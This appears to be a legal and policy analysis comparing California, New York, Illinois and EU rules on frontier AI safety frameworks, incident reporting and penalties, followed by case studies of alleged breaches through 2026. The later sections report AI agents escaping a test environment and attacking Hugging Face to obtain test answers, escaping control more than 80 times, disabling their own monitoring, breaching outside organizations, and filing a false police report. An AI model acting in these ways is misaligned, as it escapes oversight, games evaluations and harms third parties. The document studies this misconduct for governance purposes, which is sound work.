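All three laws apply to frontier developers, but only large ones, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework. Only large developers can be fined for breaking the main safety duties. Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections do not mention smaller developers.

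The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

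Each law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased models against theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these topics. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may leave less room for vague language.

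The company still decides what to promise, and none of the three laws requires the state to approve it, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation depended on the state ratifying each company's rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Detail matters for enforcement because a prosecutor cannot easily show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

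Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks before release. If it releases a model after two weeks of testing, it has broken its framework and can be fined. Before the release, however, it could shorten the promised testing period to two weeks. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and nobody could veto the change. The laws do not settle which version binds the company if it releases the model after changing the framework but before publishing the new version.

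AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed four-week rule might be obsolete within a year. But this flexibility exposes the most cautious company to the greatest legal risk, because it has made the most promises it could break.

### Reporting an incident without a credit

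California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

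These duties apply to fewer events than the word "incident" normally covers. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

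A breach of the framework is not in itself reportable. The company in the example would not have to tell anyone that it cut the testing short, unless it had to disclose this in the report it publishes with each new model. That report must summarize the company's risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework, so failing to mention the two missing weeks of testing might make it misleading.

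None of the three laws guarantees a lower fine to a developer that reports its own breach. Suppose a model evades monitoring, and the investigation reveals that the developer skipped a test its framework required. If the attorney general would seek $1 million for the skipped test, reporting the incident costs the company $1 million. Failing to report it would be a second violation, so the company could owe $2 million if caught. A company that considers only fines would report if it put the chance of detection at 50% or more. If it would also face $10 million in follow-on liability whenever the facts came out, it would report only if it put that chance at 92% or more. Waiving the fine for the skipped test would make reporting cheaper at any chance of detection without the follow-on liability, but only above 83% with it.

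The laws reduce follow-on liability somewhat by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can still pass the reports to other parts of government, and the laws do not stop an attorney general from using them as evidence. From 2027, California will publish yearly totals without naming the companies.

California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents who report a violation to the authorities with reasonable cause. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, in most cases, share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. These protections make undisclosed violations more likely to be detected, which partly compensates for the lack of on-site inspections under all three laws. The RAISE Act itself contains no such protections.

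### Severity and good faith under SB 53

SB 53 sets the fine at "an amount dependent upon the severity of the violation," up to $1 million. It doesn't define levels of severity, set base penalties or give examples. A judge deciding whether a developer that cut testing short by two weeks should pay $50,000 or $500,000 would have little else to go on. California's unfair competition law requires courts to consider how many violations there were, how long they lasted, whether they were willful and what the defendant can afford. A court might borrow those factors, but SB 53 does not require it to.

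The maximum fine applies to each violation, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. If the company released three models after two weeks of testing, an attorney general would probably count three violations. If it released one model and left it available for 100 days, the count is less clear. The Federal Power Act and the NRC's statute avoid this problem by setting maximum fines per day.

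New York and Illinois copied the severity wording and raised the maximum to $3 million for later violations. Neither state's law specifies whether a "subsequent" violation must come after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If it must, a developer could break its framework many times before the first judgment without facing the higher maximum for those violations.

SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to statements and does not excuse a breach of the framework itself. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The exception excuses such a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

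If a company announces that it has finished every required test because its engineers honestly believe so, it may later learn that a software error had skipped half of them. The law excuses the announcement if relying on the software was reasonable, but the company still failed to follow its framework. Because the mistake was honest, the attorney general might seek a lower fine or not sue, but the law doesn't guarantee this. The law sets the same $1 million maximum for a developer that skipped the tests deliberately. The NRC, by contrast, would normally treat the deliberate omission as at least a Level III violation and might not fine the honest mistake at all.

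The $1 million maximum fine is also small for the companies SB 53 covers, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If releasing a model two weeks early would bring in $10 million of extra profit, the fine would not deter a company that considered only money, even if detection were certain. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may also be able to use the unfair competition law to seek an injunction to stop the violation.

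### How the EU reaches a company's own framework

The EU AI Act (2024) applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay."

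Providers' commitment to follow a safety framework of their own comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, rather than directly from the EU AI Act. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply with the act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They also accept deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

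A signatory that breaks its framework weakens its evidence of compliance, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the act itself. The Commission said that, for the first year after August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith and would work with them. Its power to fine began in August 2026.

Article 93 gives the Commission a sequence of responses that looks more like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than anything in the state laws. The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply, require it to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, which lets it check whether the provider has fixed a problem.

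During the dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to reduce the risk. The Commission may make that offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Suppose testers find that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the provider offers to add a filter within 30 days and pay for a new outside test. A binding decision would give the Commission promises with deadlines that it could enforce, much as a confirmatory order does for the NRC.

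The act does not expressly allow fines for breaching such a decision. Article 101 allows them for failing to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested" under Article 93, but does not expressly mention commitments that a provider offered. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also let the Commission make commitments binding, and both expressly allow fines for breaking them. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is a measure under Article 93, or formally request the same measure and fine the provider if it refused. Either route would be slower and less certain than using an express power to fine.

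Article 101 of the EU AI Act permits fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented should not lead to a fine. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

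These factors omit self-reporting and past violations, although the drafters had considered both. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities for other breaches of the act, lists whether the company notified the authority of the infringement, what it did to limit the harm and whether it has been fined before for related conduct. The Commission could consider such facts as part of proportionality, but a developer deciding whether to report its own breach cannot count on the Commission doing so.

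### The four laws side by side

The upper half of the table covers each law's basic terms, and the lower half compares it with the parts of a graduated regime.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
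| Must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Indirectly, through the code of practice |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; a new state office for disclosure filings | Attorney general, in court; the emergency management agency for disclosure filings | European Commission |
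| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation | $1 million for the first violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Higher maximum for repeats | Absent | $3 million | $3 million | Absent |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| **Credit for self-reporting** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
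| **Sorting by severity** | Affects the fine; no levels | Affects the fine; no levels | Affects the fine; no levels | Affects the fine; no levels |
| **Sorting by intent** | Good-faith exception for statements only | Good-faith exception for statements only | Good-faith exception for statements only | No fine without intent or negligence |
| **Settlement** | No specific rules | No specific rules | No specific rules | Commission can make offered commitments binding |
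| **Verified remediation** | Absent | Absent | Absent, though yearly audits may reveal unrepaired breaches | Commission can require measures and test the model |
| **Escalation** | Absent | Higher maximum fine only | Higher maximum fine only | Dialogue, required measures, then withdrawal from the market |

Attorneys general routinely settle civil cases, so they can negotiate repairs and checks even without a settlement rule. But without one, a developer cannot predict what it would gain by cooperating, and two attorneys general could treat the same breach quite differently.

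New York could fill some of these gaps without a new law. Its act creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue rules. The office may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks and to provide information after a critical incident, which could include what they repaired. It cannot change the maximum fines, and the only fine it can impose itself is $1,000 a day against a developer that fails to file a basic disclosure statement or correct a false one. Illinois gives its emergency management agency the same power.

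### Audits in Illinois and California

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check on whether a developer follows its own framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the audit's result.

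The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

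In the earlier example, a good auditor would compare the release date with the testers' records and discover the missing two weeks. But the audit would check only compliance, not whether four weeks was long enough, so a company with a weak framework could receive a clean report.

The developer also chooses its auditor, who may hope to be rehired the following year. Illinois does not approve auditors or require companies to change them. The act gives state officials access to the redacted report, so they may see no more than the public does. The act doesn't require the company to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The following year's audit might show that a problem remains, but a regional grid entity would have demanded evidence for each milestone in the meantime.

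California set standards for AI auditors, without requiring anyone to hire one, through two bills that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organization or ending its designation. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

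The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. Developers have only a modest legal incentive to use it, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Under an earlier version, according to the drafting history on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption, which would have given developers a much stronger reason to get audited but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

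The two states' laws could reinforce each other. Illinois creates demand for auditors starting in 2028, and California has to define auditor qualifications by the same year. An Illinois developer could choose an organization that California has designated, though neither state requires this.

### The White House accord and federal preemption

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also promised to name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026), but like the Seoul commitments of two years earlier, it is voluntary and no court can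 enforce it.

The state laws could still make parts of the accord enforceable. If a large developer includes its promise to use an external auditor in its published framework, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise. If the developer falsely announces that it has hired an auditor, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company can avoid the requirement to keep its promise by leaving the accord out of its framework.

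Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, according to National Law Review. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that SB 53 addresses and hoped that California's experience would inform federal policy.

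The states have also prepared for a federal system that replaces only part of theirs. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that follows the designated rule meets the state's reporting duty, and failing to follow it then violates state law. Illinois offers a broader exemption from its act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it imposes no legal requirements.

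## AI breaches alleged or reported since 2025, and what followed

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has taken effect. By mid-November 2026, outsiders had accused several developers of breaking their own safety frameworks, and California had sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its models. No court had ruled on any of these accusations.

Many of the allegations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the project, includes the companies' replies, but the project is a critic of the companies. Several of the disputes are about how to interpret a sentence the company itself wrote.

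### Three disputes over a company's own wording

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives to neutral questions. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do.

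The score is undisputed, so the only question is whether the limit covered coding models. xAI said that it did not, but only after the release, when the company needed the exception, which is reason for some suspicion. California could not have fined xAI for breaking the framework, because SB 53 did not take effect until the following January. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% and met the limit by one point. That is weak evidence that the model was much safer than one scoring just above the limit.

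The next dispute arose after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics say that under OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards," but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

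OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Under OpenAI's reading, the company might never have to apply the safeguards, because they depend on an ability it cannot reliably measure.

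Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read penalties narrowly in favor of the defendant. SB 53 leaves open which approach applies to a company's framework, so a court would have to choose. Until one does, OpenAI can defend its reading against critics who call the release a violation.

Google's case, also from February, concerned when a company must retest an updated model. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." On February 12 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

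When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run additional evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that users had had an unannounced new model for seven days. The timing supports that inference but does not prove it. If Google did run the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results.

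### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September 2026 allegation against OpenAI depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the framework, the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company assigns the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier requires particular protections.

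OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the safety reports for these releases gave any tiers or had sections matching the four categories. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework and had given Astra the highest cyber rating, "critical." The company said this framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyber risk if the two sets of ratings correspond, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

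OpenAI could also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. The dispute would then be about whether its safety reports adequately summarized its assessments. The attorney general, unlike outsiders, could check this by asking for the internal records.

Even if the allegation is correct, the size of the fine is hard to predict. Three releases could count as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. California has not announced any action over the tiers.

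### Anthropic's separate document and its pause pledge

Anthropic changed its promises rather than breaking them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to consist of commitments to apply specified protections or pause if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding protections for them.

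If that description is right, SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the thinner document, while the RSP's more detailed promises remain voluntary. The law's ban on misleading statements could still apply if Anthropic made false statements about how it followed the RSP. But the attorney general could not fine the company just for departing from the RSP, unless a court decided that the RSP was also part of the framework the law requires.

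In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's staff gave two reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have required a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

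His account is useful evidence because he helped write the policy. It describes the same temptation a utility faces when it rates the risk of its own breach. However, it is also a justification for removing an inconvenient promise. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

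Gallagher sees the two documents as an attempt to minimize what the law could enforce. A more generous explanation is that a company can promise more in a voluntary document because it does not risk a fine for every lapse. If SB 53 had made the whole RSP binding, Anthropic might have weakened it sooner. A thin legal document is consistent with both explanations, so it does not show which is right.

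OpenAI also keeps a legal document separate from its main policy. In the legal document, it promises an assessment of loss of control that, according to the Midas Project, is missing from the main policy. A company that treats its legal document as a formality may therefore overlook a promise it made only there.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models ran as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. They escaped this environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

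Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, data or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own services or customers' data.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. According to the state's complaint, the company said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after it happened. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company in that position would probably not have qualified for a waiver, because the victim already knew about the attack. However, OpenAI published far more about its failure than a victim could have found out from outside.

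OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of its own research systems. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot." OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and better monitoring. It also commissioned and published an independent report and notified the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

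On September 16 OpenAI published a policy for disclosing such incidents, saying it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, citing Reuters). This resembles the FAA's practice of accepting a report before the airline has finished investigating. But OpenAI receives no credit for following the policy, and unless the policy is part of its SB 53 framework, the state cannot fine OpenAI simply for abandoning it.

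### From subpoena to lawsuit

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on September 30. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident.

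Less than seven weeks later, on November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. Mint calls it the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. At least eight other states were already suing the company, but over harm they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults who used it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out or removed protections that its public models have, and used a testing environment with known flaws. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' systems.

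Removing the protections is not necessarily careless, because developers' safety frameworks depend on knowing what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards, and developers often remove them during tests to find out. The more serious allegations are that OpenAI failed to contain a model with its protections removed and did not notice when it got out. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the evaluation nonprofit METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If so, weak monitoring may be common in the industry. That would support OpenAI's claim that it is not unusual, but it would not show that its precautions were adequate.

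The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable," while OpenAI had called it unprecedented. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he thought it was the first instance of something so autonomous, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both descriptions could be accurate if the attack was the first of its kind but earlier escapes should have led OpenAI to expect it. What OpenAI's staff knew about those escapes will therefore matter more than whether anything similar had happened elsewhere.

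### Eighty incidents and few details

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger number is OpenAI's own count, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

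The complaint describes some of the incidents in general terms. It alleges that agents gained access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information, and that others obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Some of the remaining incidents may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody. A grid regulator would sort such a list by risk before deciding what to do, but California says that OpenAI has not given it enough detail.

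The state accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only at a high level.

This is one side's account of an exchange that the public has not seen. OpenAI's answers may have been incomplete because it was withholding damaging facts or protecting other organizations' security, or because seven weeks was too short to gather everything. It also had a legal reason to be cautious, since any detail it provided could become evidence against it. The state did use the figure of 80 this way, and Bonta repeated it when he announced the lawsuit. Now that the case is in court, the state can demand documents through discovery, and a judge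 can decide which ones OpenAI must hand over.

### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint makes two claims, and its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and "unlawful" can include violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the claim under that law.

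The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." In the complaint's introduction, it uses this allegation mainly to argue that the company's assurances to the public were misleading, whereas in an SB 53 case, breaking the published framework would itself be the violation.

For the second claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct interfered with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society. OpenAI might answer that developers learn to make dangerous models safer by testing them, though that would defend testing in general better than testing in a poorly contained environment.

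The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both companies, the total would be $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted every misleading statement that reached a customer.

Other remedies are probably more important to the state. It wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. If OpenAI later broke such an order, the state could ask the judge to enforce it without proving the original case again, just as the NRC can enforce a confirmatory order without doing so. SB 53 provides for fines but does not itself create a power to order safer testing.

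The complaint also seeks restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Those profits may be hard to calculate, since OpenAI was still testing the models and at least one was not on sale. The state would have to connect the unsafe tests to products OpenAI sold later, or show that misleading statements about safety brought in customers.

SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury, and nobody has reported either. A later discovery comes closer to the category that requires no injury, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues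 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether the law required a report would depend on whether the agents' conduct met both criteria.

Pusateri, responding for OpenAI, said the lawsuit seemed to target one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab." He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its system for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. The statement does not address the difference between 80 incidents and 27, or the alleged gaps in OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas. International Business Times UK noted that the case was still at the allegation stage, and press reports through November 17 described no later filings.

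### Anthropic's incidents and the federal inquiry

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These pauses probably cost the companies more than the $2,500 penalties would, although neither has published a figure.

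California's lawsuit names only OpenAI. The difference in how the state has treated OpenAI and Anthropic could reflect the seriousness of the attack on Hugging Face, which was large and visible, or the companies' conduct afterward, since the state says OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. Timing could also explain it, since the attorney general is monitoring the whole industry. The office has no published policy on how it chooses cases, so Anthropic cannot know whether its own disclosure helped it.

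Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a broader suit under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Its examples include an Anthropic model that allegedly submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and an OpenAI model that tried to hack a university's digital library.

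The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than penalties, which only public prosecutors can seek under that law. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the challenged practice. That could be difficult for organizations whose own systems the models did not attack. If the case proceeds, it would let outsiders take part in enforcement, which SB 53 reserves for the attorney general.

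An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures cannot have caused it. The FTC has not announced any findings. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

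### Who responded to each case

Public authorities have acted openly only on the cyber incidents. In the disputes about what a framework required, outsiders accused the companies, and the companies judged their own compliance.

| Case | Regulators and prosecutors | Outsiders | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | No public action | The Midas Project criticized the release | Said the limit did not cover a coding model |
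| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | No public action | The Midas Project and two analysts rejected OpenAI's reading | Called its own wording ambiguous |
| Google's Deep Think update | No public action | The Midas Project asked for the evaluations | Said it had run additional ones |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | No public action | The Midas Project alleged violations of SB 53 | Said it was confident that it had complied |
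| Anthropic's pause pledge | No public action | The Midas Project criticized the change | Cited competition and pressure on its own assessments |
| OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents | California investigated and sued; the FTC is investigating the industry | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI; four nonprofits sued | Published reports, paused some training and promised stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's breaches of outside systems | The FTC is investigating the industry | Four nonprofits sued | Disclosed the breaches and paused some tests and training |

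## Whether graduated enforcement suits AI safety commitments

Graduated enforcement depends on six conditions: clear rules, a way to measure severity, a real chance of detection, a verifier with access, repeated dealings between company and regulator, and a credible top sanction. Some of these already hold for AI developers, and new laws could create most of the others. Clear rules may be the hardest to establish because developers write their own.

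### Rules clear enough to break

Few sentences in an AI safety framework are as clear as a requirement that a utility test a relay within six years. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

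The criteria are demanding, and the study calls them aspirational. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before it dropped its pause pledge. The study also scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little does badly. But the written commitment matters most for enforcement, because a court can hold a company only to what it wrote.

The wording of developers' safety commitments affects whether a court could enforce them. No developer sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Most define dangerous capabilities with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Meta's highest danger level applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a prosecutor might have to show that no other model could have enabled it.

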